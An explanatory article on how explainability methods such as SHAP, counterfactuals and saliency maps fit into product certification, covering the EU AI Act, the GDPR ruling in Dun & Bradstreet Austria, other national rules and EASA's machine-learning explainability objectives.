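# Explainability tools in AI certification: use by certifying authorities and as a required product feature

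## What are AI certification and explanation methods, and where could they meet?

Certification is confirmation by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Lifts, pacemakers and aircraft engines all go through some form of it, and regulators are now extending it to products that contain artificial intelligence (AI). An explanation method is a technique for describing how an AI model reached an output, or how the model works overall. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI. Many current models are too large for anyone to read, so even their developers often cannot tell why a model produced a particular output. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about whether explanation methods should therefore be part of certification, and about who should run them.

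### How a conventional product gets certified

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) uses a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover as the worked example in a guide to IEC 61508, its general standard for safety-related electronic systems. When operators lift the cover to clean the blade, a switch cuts the motor and applies a brake.

The product's developer begins with a hazard analysis, which identifies what could injure someone and what would prevent it. For the blade, the analysis might show that the brake has to act once the cover has risen 5 mm and stop the blade within one second. Those two figures define the safety function. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function must be, based on how bad the injury could be (a bruise or an amputated hand) and how often people lift the cover (many times a day or less than once a month). IEC 61508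 has four grades of dependability, called safety integrity levels, and the guide puts the blade's brake at level 2.

Meeting a level means different things for hardware and software. Engineers can measure how quickly switches and motors wear out. Software does not wear out; its faults come from design mistakes and recur whenever the same conditions do. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes the established approach, in which developers apply increasingly rigorous techniques to the software as the required level rises. Confidence in the software comes from how people designed and checked it rather than from a direct measurement of its failure rate.

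The developer next compiles a file of evidence. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027, this file must contain the risk assessment, the design drawings and the results of calculations and tests. It must also contain the source code or programming logic of the safety software if a national authority gives reasons for needing it. If the developer follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard with special legal status, the product is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

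Conformity assessment is the whole procedure of showing that a product meets its legal requirements. Makers of most machinery may carry it out themselves, but for a short list of riskier categories they need a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has designated for third-party assessments. The list includes safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning. Strictly speaking, only the third-party assessment is certification. A notified body's assessors may not design, make, sell or use the kind of product they assess, and the pay of its top managers may not depend on the number or results of its assessments.

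Certifiers, which may be public authorities, notified bodies or private certification companies, work mostly from material the developer provides. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 specialists in certification and explainable AI. Two of them pointed out that certifiers check whether the evidence satisfies the standard but assume that it describes the product correctly. That assumption is usually tolerable for a circuit diagram.

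### Why learned models strain the procedure

A credit model learns its decision rule from past loans, so nobody writes the rule down as someone did with the 5 mm in the blade machine. The developer chooses the data, the type of model and the training procedure, and training produces the rule. As Khlaaf puts it, the design of such a model "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A reviewer can check all the training code, find no errors, and still know very little about which applicants the model will turn down.

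This removes what software certification relied on. Khlaaf found in 2023 that several of the usual ways of building confidence in software, including static analysis (checking code without running it) and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of the code), did not carry over to learned models, and that replacements were missing or unfinished. A tolerable failure rate is also hard to set when the failures are new and difficult to count.

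Testing also works less well for learned models. One of the specialists whom Fresz and colleagues interviewed named two assumptions that have long helped people certify software. The "uniformity hypothesis" is that a result for one test input holds for a whole class of similar inputs. An engineer who has tried the brake with the cover at 6 mm and at 90 mm can reasonably skip most heights in between, because the switch has only two states. With a credit model, it is much less clear which applicants can be grouped this way, and one applicant's approval may be a poor guide to the decision for someone in the next street with a slightly higher income. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that a skilled programmer does not make wholly unpredictable errors. A learned model has no programmer in that sense, and its errors can look random.

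The same code trained on different data is in effect a different product, so a certifier has to consider whether the data were representative and free of errors, which is a minor concern for ordinary software. Some systems also keep learning after they are sold, so the product in use drifts away from the one the certifier examined.

Conventional safety-related electronics are also usually too complex for anyone to test all their possible behaviour, as the IEC guide, written in 2004 without machine learning in mind, already acknowledged. Machine learning differs because engineers can no longer infer predictable behaviour from careful design. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a clash between the trial-and-error way in which developers build learned models and the document-centred, stage-by-stage process in aviation standards. Even so, it reports that some learned components,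 such as a classifier for runway signs, have proved compatible with conventional aviation assurance up to level C, the middle of five levels of criticality. Coverage of the higher levels is less complete: a literature review that the paper cites found no single method sufficient across the whole range.

One response is to ask the developer for an assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the system is safe enough in its setting. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS, a framework of this kind for machine learning that guides developers through the stages from data to deployment. Assurance cases can include many kinds of evidence, and explanations could be one of them, since they concern what the model relies on, which code review no longer reveals.

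### The families of explanation methods

Explanations differ in scope and in the access they require. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as one refused loan, while a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. Some explanations require only black-box access, which lets a person submit inputs and see outputs. Others require white-box access, which also includes the model's parameters and internal computations.

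**Feature attribution** scores each input for its contribution to the output. The best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, can work with black-box access, but others, such as Integrated Gradients, need the model's internals. For a loan decision, the result is a list of numbers, and for an image it is a heatmap over the pixels.

**Concept-based methods** describe a model's decision in terms that people use, such as "striped" or "square-shaped". They were developed to address a weakness in those heatmaps, which can highlight a zebra without showing whether the model responded to its outline or its stripes. These methods usually need white-box access to the model.

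**Counterfactual explanations** show which changes to the inputs would have changed the output. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been slightly higher. These explanations are designed to disclose little else about the model. This makes the model harder for a competitor to copy, but the applicant still learns enough to challenge the decision or try again.

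**Mechanistic interpretability** works from the bottom up. Researchers trace the model's computations and look for circuits, small groups of connected neurons that produce a particular behaviour. This always requires white-box access.

**Inherently interpretable models**, such as a scorecard or a short list of rules, are simple enough to read without a separate explanation technique. But not everyone can read them, which is why Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable". A skilled reader can follow a linear regression, but its weights mean nothing to most borrowers, who would need an explanation in ordinary words.

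The other families mostly produce post-hoc explanations, computed after training for models that nobody can read directly. Their faithfulness, or how closely they match what the model computes, is an open question in each case. An explanation taken directly from the workings of a readable model does not have this problem.

### A worked example

SHAP is the explanation method that practitioners use most often. It is based on cooperative game theory (Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo, 2026, *Explainable AI*). The Shapley value was originally a rule for dividing a payoff among players who had earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs and the payoff is the model's score.

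Suppose a credit model uses income and postcode, and gives higher scores to safer borrowers. For one applicant, the expected score is 0.50 with neither input known, 0.70 with only income known, 0.40 with only postcode known and 0.50 with both known. When only income is known, the expected score is the average over postcodes, with income fixed at this applicant's value. How much an input changes the expected score depends on which inputs were already known, so the method averages that change over every order in which the inputs can be added.

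| Order | Income's step | Postcode's step |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then postcode | 0.50 to 0.70: +0.20 | 0.70 to 0.50: −0.20 |
| Postcode, then income | 0.40 to 0.50: +0.10 | 0.50 to 0.40: −0.10 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.15 |

For a model with n inputs, the same rule gives input i the contribution φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]. The sum runs over all n! orders of the inputs, S is the set of inputs that come before input i, and v(S) is the expected score given only the inputs in S. The contributions always add up to the gap between the starting expectation and the final score, which in this case is zero. The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so practical tools approximate the contributions.

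The applicant's final score is 0.50, the same score the model would give with no information about the applicant, so an examiner would see nothing unusual in it. The attribution, however, shows that postcode and income shifted the score by equal amounts in opposite directions. A certifier might well want to know this, since postcodes can act as proxies for ethnicity or class.

These numbers have limits even when they are calculated correctly. They do not show whether the model should use postcode, which depends on the law and on how well postcode predicts default. The −0.15 is also an average of two different effects, since postcode lowers the model's output for this applicant by 0.20 when income is already known and by 0.10 when it is not. A tester could have found the effect without an explanation method by resubmitting the same applicant with other postcodes, but only if they thought to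 vary the postcode.

### Three arrangements

Proposals to bring explanations into certification tend to run together three quite different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who produces the explanation | Who reads it | What it is meant to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's evidence | The developer, before the assessment | The certifier | That the model decides on sound grounds, as the developer claims |
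| Certifier's test | The certifier, on the system under assessment | The certifier's own specialists | Whether the model has faults that the developer missed or left out |
| Product function | The product, while in use | The user, or the person whom the output affects | Why this output came out, so that the reader can rely on it, correct it or contest it |

Evidence from the developer fits most easily into existing practice. The maker of the credit model would compute Shapley values for a few thousand past applicants and add them to the file, next to the accuracy figures. Car makers already have a precedent in ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise from a vehicle's intended functions. Fresz and colleagues report that the standard recommends analysing whether a learned component bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts, and developers can make that analysis a pass/fail criterion.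 The developer still chooses the method, the cases and the presentation, so how far a certifier can rely on the result is a separate problem.

If the certifier runs the methods, it also makes those choices and bears the costs. It needs at least the right to query the model as often as the method requires, white-box access for any mechanistic method, and staff who can interpret the output.

Vinuesa and colleagues liken explanation to structural inspection and want regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They would compare a model's explanations with known physical laws, watch how the explanations shift under stress tests, and treat inconsistent attributions as a sign of uncertainty in the model. Regulators could then examine the audit trail. But they don't specify who would generate it. This matters because a certifier would have to assess a developer's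 trail as a claim, but could treat its own as a finding.

An explanation that is a product function serves people other than the certifier. A loan officer might see the main factors behind a score, and the applicant might get a counterfactual from the bank, which is the deployer (the organisation that uses the system on its own authority). The EU's machinery regulation contains a modest duty of this type. Where relevant, makers of autonomous machinery with self-evolving behaviour must adapt it to tell operators, in a comprehensible way, "what it is going to do and why". The certifier then confirms that the function is there and works, much as it does with the brake on the blade.

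The same software could serve all of these purposes, which is probably why people who disagree about it are so often discussing different uses. Borrowers cannot read a SHAP chart, which is a reason not to show them one but not a reason to withhold it from a certifier. Similarly, if a specialist catches a serious bug with SHAP, that doesn't show that customers would benefit from it.

Certifying explainability as a property is a separate task, because it tests the explanation itself. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) suggests how this might be done. The paper derives a list of desirable properties from the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. It then scores explanation methods between 0 and 1 for qualities such as faithfulness and robustness, and looks for the methods that best fit each duty in the Act.

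Gyevnar and colleagues argue that an assessor should treat the explanation tool and the system it explains as one unit, because a tool that does well in isolation may mislead in the setting where it is used, and a wrong explanation arguably does more damage than none. They acknowledge that if replacing an outdated explanation component triggers a new certification, even when the system's decisions stay exactly the same, the developer has a reason to keep the old one.

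A bad product can also score highly for explainability. For example, a lender could publish a one-page scorecard that deducts fifteen points for living in certain postcodes. Anyone could read it, and the explanation of every refusal would be faithful.

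## What must developers explain under current law?

The EU AI Act requires developers to provide a good deal of information about how their systems work and to design systems that people can supervise. It does not name SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method. Lawyers and engineers still disagree about whether a developer can meet these requirements for a large model without using such methods.

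These duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex I of the Act lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party assessment. Systems are also high-risk if they are put to certain uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, sorting job applications, scoring exams and identifying people from their faces. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives the opacity of AI systems as one reason for the rules, because opacity makes it hard to detect unfair treatment of a job applicant or a benefits claimant.

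### The technical file

Article 11 requires the provider, the Act's word for the developer, to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, names national authorities and notified bodies as the readers. The documentation must show them "in a clear and comprehensive form" that the system complies.

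Annex IV sets the minimum contents. Several entries come close to requiring an explanation: "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The last phrase is hard to apply because "parameters" in machine learning usually means the numbers that training adjusts, and a large model has billions of them. The drafters may have meant inputs such as income and postcode. The wording seems to let the maker of a credit model provide either a SHAP ranking of the inputs across many applicants or a paragraph of prose and a few test results.

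Annex IV also requires the provider to assess "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by deployers. This is the file's clearest reference to explanation tools, but the provider only has to assess what is needed. It could conclude, with reasons, that a good manual is enough.

Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The 2026 amendment extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to somewhat larger "small mid-caps". The Commission designs the form, so it will influence how much evidence about a model's reasoning assessors receive from these companies.

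A developer that bought its model from someone else may not be able to examine it at all. The amended Article 25 therefore requires the developer and its supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. If someone turns another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the article also requires the original company to disclose known limitations and failure modes and provide targeted access for testing. The original company is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

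### What the deployer has to be able to interpret

Article 13 applies to the product itself. The provider must make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use that describe, "where applicable", the system's technical ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output".

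On a literal reading, a provider whose system has no such ability has nothing to describe. But the general requirement that deployers be able to interpret the output is not qualified by "where applicable", so the provider would still have to show how deployers can do so.

What Article 13 requires depends largely on the meaning of "interpret". Suppose a bank receives a credit score of 0.50, with instructions that say what the score predicts, how often the model is wrong and for which groups it is less accurate. The bank can interpret the score in that it knows what the number means and how far to trust it, but it doesn't know why this applicant got 0.50. If that understanding is enough, ordinary testing and documentation can satisfy Article 13. If the bank must also understand why the applicant got the score, the provider of a complex model needs something like an explanation method.

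Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to interpret the output correctly, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". The Act mentions tools here only as an example, and only those that are available. The provider may build an oversight measure into the product or specify one for the deployer to put in place, so an explanation tool need not come with the model. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training and authority.

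### What the affected person can ask for

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer's decision, based on the output of an Annex III system, affects them significantly and, in their view, adversely. They can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken". For example, a borrower can ask a bank why it refused a loan. The right excludes critical infrastructure systems. It also doesn't cover Annex I products, so a patient has no equivalent claim under Article 86 against a hospital that relied on an AI-equipped scanner.

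Under Article 86, the deployer must explain the decision, and the model's output may be only part of that decision. A bank might tell an applicant that the score put the application into manual review and that a loan officer then refused it because of two missed payments. That explanation may well satisfy Article 86 without describing what happened inside the model.

If the score did determine the decision, the bank depends on the developer's software to explain it. The Act only loosely connects the developer's duty of transparency under Article 13 with the bank's duty to explain under Article 86. Article 13 ties the required degree of transparency to the obligations in Section 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. A bank that wants software that can give customers reasons would be wise to require it in the purchase contract.

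Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Data protection law sometimes does, so *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) analyses the two together.

### Does the Act require an explanation method?

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* argues that EU rules "implicitly" require explainable AI and that the kind of explanation needed varies by provision. On its reading, Article 86 calls for a local explanation, produced after the decision, that is faithful, stable and short but need not cover the model's full rationale. The technical file needs a detailed, complete global explanation, produced in advance. Articles 13 and 14 need some of both.

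The Act doesn't use technical terms such as "faithfulness" or "sparsity". A legal expert who co-wrote the paper derived these properties from a close reading of the text and its aims. They are a useful specification for developers who have decided to use an explanation method, but weaker evidence that developers have to use one.

Gyevnar and colleagues warn against treating the transparency provisions in the 2023 draft of the Act as engineering instructions. They argue that transparency in the law is a means to other ends, especially accountability. They distinguish accountability, which lets people assign blame when an output turns out to be wrong, from trustworthiness, which gives users good reasons to accept an output. Records of who approved the model and what they knew might do more for accountability than a heatmap.

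In *Unlocking the Black Box*, Pavlidis (2024) regarded explainability as one of the Act's fundamental principles and argued that authorities cannot ensure compliance without clear explanations of how systems decide. But Pavlidis accepted that the exact techniques and requirements were still undetermined.

The Act is probably best read as requiring certain results while letting developers choose how to achieve them. A lender with a one-page scorecard can satisfy Articles 11, 13 and 14 without any post-hoc method. A lender with a large neural network must still describe the relevance of its "parameters", and it probably cannot do so credibly without some analysis of what the model relies on. Whether that analysis counts as XAI is partly a matter of terminology. Technical standards could settle much of this by specifying what is sufficient to comply.

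A developer who uses explanation methods may still fall short of what the law requires. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) looked beyond the AI Act to data protection, product safety and liability, and the duty of company managers to check the plausibility of advice before following it. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties and that current methods do not fully provide them, with correctness among the main shortfalls.

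*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) objects that people often offer explainability as the sole basis for legal compliance, and argues for "justifiable" AI instead. It reports that tax lawyers found the output of explanation methods completely unlike the explanations they normally use. The objection is strongest against treating an attribution as a complete legal answer, but a lawyer for someone refused a loan still has to find out that the model used the postcode before asking whether it should have.

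### Who assesses the developer's compliance

For most Annex III systems, no outside body examines any of this before the product goes on sale.

| High-risk system | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications; otherwise a notified body |
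| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | Usually a notified body, under the procedure in the product law |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft, cars and now machinery | Whoever the sector's own law designates |

The credit model is therefore not certified in the strict sense. Its maker writes the file, judges that it meets the Act, and keeps it for ten years in case a market surveillance authority asks for it. People outside the company might never read an explanation in that file.

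The 2026 amendment also limits third-party assessment of Annex I products. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The amendment clarifies that manufacturers keep this option when they add a high-risk AI component, provided they also apply standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

Machinery moved from Section A to Section B, so Articles 11, 13 and 14 no longer apply directly to a machine like the one with the rotating blade, even if its safety component uses AI. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. It also has until 2 August 2027 to specify where other product laws already give equivalent protection. It may limit specific duties in those cases, including those on documentation, transparency and oversight.

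### When the duties begin

Under the original Act, most of the high-risk rules would have applied from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The delay is sixteen months for Annex III and, according to the website guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, twelve months for Annex I.

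A provider that lawfully sells the first unit of a model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A credit model that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay in use for years without the information that Article 13 requires. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

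It is unclear whether anyone yet owes an explanation under Article 86. The amendment postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems and does not mention Article 86, which on its face has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1, so a bank could argue that until December 2027 it has no "high-risk" system in the legal sense and owes nobody an explanation. An applicant could reply that the legislators postponed some parts of the Act by name, but not Article 86. The bank could also rely on the exemption for systems already on the market.

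### The €10 phone contract

A refused applicant may have a stronger claim under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is already in force. When Gyevnar and colleagues wrote in 2023, scholars disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. The company objected that this information was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against it in 2019, noting that the company had given CK a score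 and told her only that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting".

CK then had to get the ruling enforced. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already told her enough. She challenged this decision before Vienna's administrative court, which noticed that the information she had received could hardly be true. It showed that she had very good credit, but the actual assessment had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

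The Vienna court appointed an expert, who proposed a demanding standard. The company would have to disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. It would also have to list the scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check whether the company had applied the same rule.

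The Court of Justice held that a person in CK's position may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step qualifies. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.

For profiling of this kind, the judgment says the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation. The company can produce it by resubmitting her data with altered figures, which requires only black-box access.

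The Court did not require counterfactuals or say that they will always be enough. Usually several changes would have reversed a refusal, and the company picks which one to report. A bank may truthfully say that a higher income would have reversed the refusal but omit that a different postcode would have done the same.

A plausible post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would not meet the "actually applied" standard, whatever method produced it, so the Court has in effect made faithfulness a legal requirement. But the person who receives the explanation has little way to check it. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify it, and the Court's answer includes no such condition. The Court did say that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between the score it reported to her and the one it actually used.

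The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that EU law does not allow a general rule, like Austria's, that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

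This right is narrower than Article 86 in one respect, because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions by a loan officer who uses a score as one consideration among several. The Court reduced this difference in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

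### Duties outside the EU

US credit law places the duty to explain on the lender. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a creditor that turns someone down to give the specific principal reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. Telling the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the credit scoring system scored, but the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason.

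The commentary also suggests ways to select the reasons, such as comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed and reporting the largest shortfalls. This is a simple feature attribution for a points-based scorecard. When a model's inputs interact, a method such as SHAP has to allocate points to each factor before they can be compared this way. Of the rules compared here, Regulation B may come closest to requiring an explanation method in practice, though it was written for scorecards and lets the lender choose the method.

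For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies largely on guidance. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles for machine-learning devices. The principles encourage manufacturers to communicate a device's intended use, its performance and, when available, its logic.

A US statute gives some developers a stronger incentive to explain their software's output. Software that makes recommendations to clinicians can fall outside the legal definition of a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for this exemption. If a product meets the other conditions, an adequate explanation exempts it from FDA review instead of serving as evidence in that review.

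Canada's financial supervisor published the final version of Guideline E-23, on managing model risk, in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI models at federally regulated banks and insurers, including those bought from vendors, and treats explainability as part of managing that risk. The institution that uses the model is accountable to the supervisor, so the guideline affects vendors mainly through their customers' demands.

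South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026, though the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Companies that develop "high-impact" AI or offer services based on it must prepare and carry out a plan to explain the system's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. They must do so only as far as is technically feasible, so the developer of a very opaque model may have to explain less than the developer of a simple one. The EU Court of Justice, by contrast, refused to accept complexity as an excuse.

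### Whom each rule binds

| Rule | Duty on the product's maker | Duty on the organisation using it | Names a required explanation method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Document the system's logic, design choices and tests | None | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Design the system so that deployers can interpret its output; supply instructions | None under this article | No |
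| AI Act, Article 14 | Design the system for effective human oversight | Assign competent overseers, under Article 26 | No; mentions available tools as an example |
| AI Act, Article 86 | None stated | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
| GDPR, as interpreted in the Dun & Bradstreet case | None as maker | Explain the procedure and principles actually applied | No; a counterfactual may suffice |
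| US Regulation B | None | State the specific principal reasons for refusing credit | No; suggests ways to select reasons |
| FDA transparency principles | Voluntary: communicate the device's logic when available | None | No |
| Canada's Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | None directly | Manage explainability as part of model risk | No |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Plan and provide explanations where technically feasible | The same, if it offers AI-based services | No |

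## How do certification schemes already treat explainability?

None of these laws specifies an explanation method, so the detail has to come from certification schemes and technical standards. Aviation has one of the most detailed treatments. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, lists 19 explainability objectives in Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024).

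The concept paper is non-binding guidance. It shows developers, called "applicants" in aviation rules, what EASA is likely to expect. EASA can also apply parts of it to a particular project through a Certification Review Item, a document that settles how the agency will assess an unusual feature.

EASA splits explainability by audience. Development and post-operations explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need to understand the model itself. Operational explainability is for people who work with the system, such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need to understand how it reached a particular result.

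Both supplement what EASA calls learning assurance, which is evidence that the training data and process were sound and that the model performs as intended. Without that evidence, the agency considers explainability "impractical". An explanation of how a model finds runways is of little use without evidence that it does find them. EASA also accepts that learning assurance may leave the inner design of a neural network unclear, and expects explanation methods to supply some of what is missing.

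### Who needs an explanation, and of what

Suppose a company wants approval for a camera system that locates the runway during landing. Under objective EXP-01, the company lists everyone who needs explanations, other than the crew, and states each group's role, responsibilities and expected expertise. The list would probably include the company's test engineers, EASA's reviewers and accident investigators.

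Under EXP-02, the company states what each group needs. At a minimum, EASA wants the explanations to strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias in the trained model, and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. For example, a reviewer might want to know whether the network responds to the runway or to an access road that runs beside it in most of the training images.

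It is hard to show the absence of unintended behaviour with an explanation method. A saliency map, which is a heatmap over the pixels, might show that the network attends to the road in the tested images, but it can't show that nothing similar happens in untested ones. EASA asks only that explanations "support" this goal, so presumably most of the evidence has to come from testing and safety analysis.

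Under EXP-03, the company identifies and documents the methods that meet these needs. These methods may explain the model as a whole (global), individual outputs (local), or both. For examples, EASA points to a 2021 report it wrote with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learning systems for aircraft. For convolutional networks, a type of image model, the suggested global methods include visualising the network's filters and finding the inputs that most strongly activate parts of it. The suggested local methods include saliency maps and local approximations, the family that includes LIME. EASA calls this list illustrative and expects better techniques to emerge.

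The developer therefore chooses the methods and also describes the needs they must meet. A company could claim that a reviewer needs little and then meet those needs with a few saliency maps. The reviewer could object, but the concept paper sets no minimum number of cases and no threshold for explanation quality, so the two sides would have to negotiate.

A good argument for leaving the choice open is that if EASA had written the image techniques of 2021 into its objectives, they would fit badly with models that predict climb rates or plan routes. A separate objective on training requires the developer to include the "explainability capabilities of the selected model" when it records its requirements for the learning process, while it can still pick a more readable model.

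The developer can reuse some of this work. If the developer puts an approved model into a new installation, EASA expects the list of audiences and their needs to stay the same, but the developer has to reassess the explanation methods. For a new application, the developer has to revisit all three objectives.

### Confidence, monitoring and recording

The next six objectives concern functions the developer has to build. The runway system would have to indicate the confidence level of its output (EXP-04) and check that its inputs fall within the conditions for which the developer has guaranteed its performance (EXP-05). For example, if the training images contained no heavy fog, the system should detect when the aircraft is flying through it. The system would also have to check that its outputs stay within specified performance limits (EXP-06) and that its confidence stays at the specified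 level (EXP-07).

None of this explains why the network placed the runway where it did. These functions are listed under explainability objectives, but a machine-learning researcher would probably classify them as uncertainty estimation and monitoring. A pilot may still find a warning about fog more useful than a saliency map. The objectives fit the weaker reading of "interpret" in the AI Act, under which it is enough to know what an output means and how far to trust it.

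EXP-08 requires the system's recorded data to include the results of this monitoring. EXP-09 requires a means of recording and retrieving the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards. EASA intends this data for airlines monitoring whether their operations remain safe, developers looking for problems such as a gradual change in the inputs, and official investigators reconstructing an accident.

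Recording should start automatically, no later than when the system starts. Investigators must be able to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. An airborne system needs a crashworthy memory that keeps its data for long periods without power.

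The guidance calls for a record of inputs and outputs but does not mention the model's internal computations. An investigator could often make up for that by later running the recorded images through the same version of the model and applying an explanation method. This works only if identical inputs produce identical outputs. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) points out that a fixed model may give different outputs for the same input if it samples them at random, as chatbots usually do.

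### Explanations for the crew

EASA proposes five attributes for assessing operational explanations. Under a preliminary objective, EXP-10, the developer identifies which of the system's outputs need explaining.

| Attribute | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Understandability (EXP-11) | Present the explanation clearly and unambiguously |
| Relevance (EXP-12) | Include what the user needs to judge whether the decision or action is appropriate |
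| Level of abstraction (EXP-13 and 14) | Fit the amount of detail to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and their trust in the system; let users adjust it where the system allows |
| Timeliness (EXP-15 and 16) | Decide when the explanation appears, and provide more on request |
| Validity (EXP-17) | Ensure that the explanation is valid |

EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might go well beyond feature attribution and cover the goal of an action, the assumptions behind the training, the weight of each factor, a trade-off between cost and risk, or the source of the data. Two pilots may disagree only because they get their weather information from different sources, so a system that uses a third source should disclose it.

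When a system should explain an action depends on the action's consequences. A system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew first, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the crew may have no time to read an explanation, so it can wait until afterwards. EASA also counts what crews learn about the system in training as "latent explainability", since they can use it to work out why the system acted. A developer could therefore meet part of the need for explainability with a good training course instead of software.

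EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept a shorter explanation, while those who distrust it may want more. This makes its advice on detail awkward, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would be content with the least information but most needs a reason to doubt it. EASA does recognise that explanations should not always raise trust, since one that warns of a malfunction should lower it.

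Of the attributes in the table, validity is the closest to faithfulness, and EASA gives it the least attention. The validity objective, EXP-17, is a single sentence with no suggested means of compliance. For the other attributes, EASA describes what might count as compliance, sometimes at length. It gives developers plenty of advice on how to word and time an explanation, but none on how to show that the explanation matches what the model computed.

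*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) concerns a British project's digital twin, or detailed simulation, of UK airspace, in which AI agents direct the aircraft. One claim in the project's assurance case is that the agents can explain their plans accurately enough. Trainee controllers have to show that they can plan, so the agents must show their plans too, and the simulator displays these as the strips that controllers use. To check validity, the project relies on people to assess the agents' planning. An experienced controller can judge whether a plan is sensible and watch whether the agent sticks to it, but it is much harder to tell from the display why the agent preferred that plan to another.

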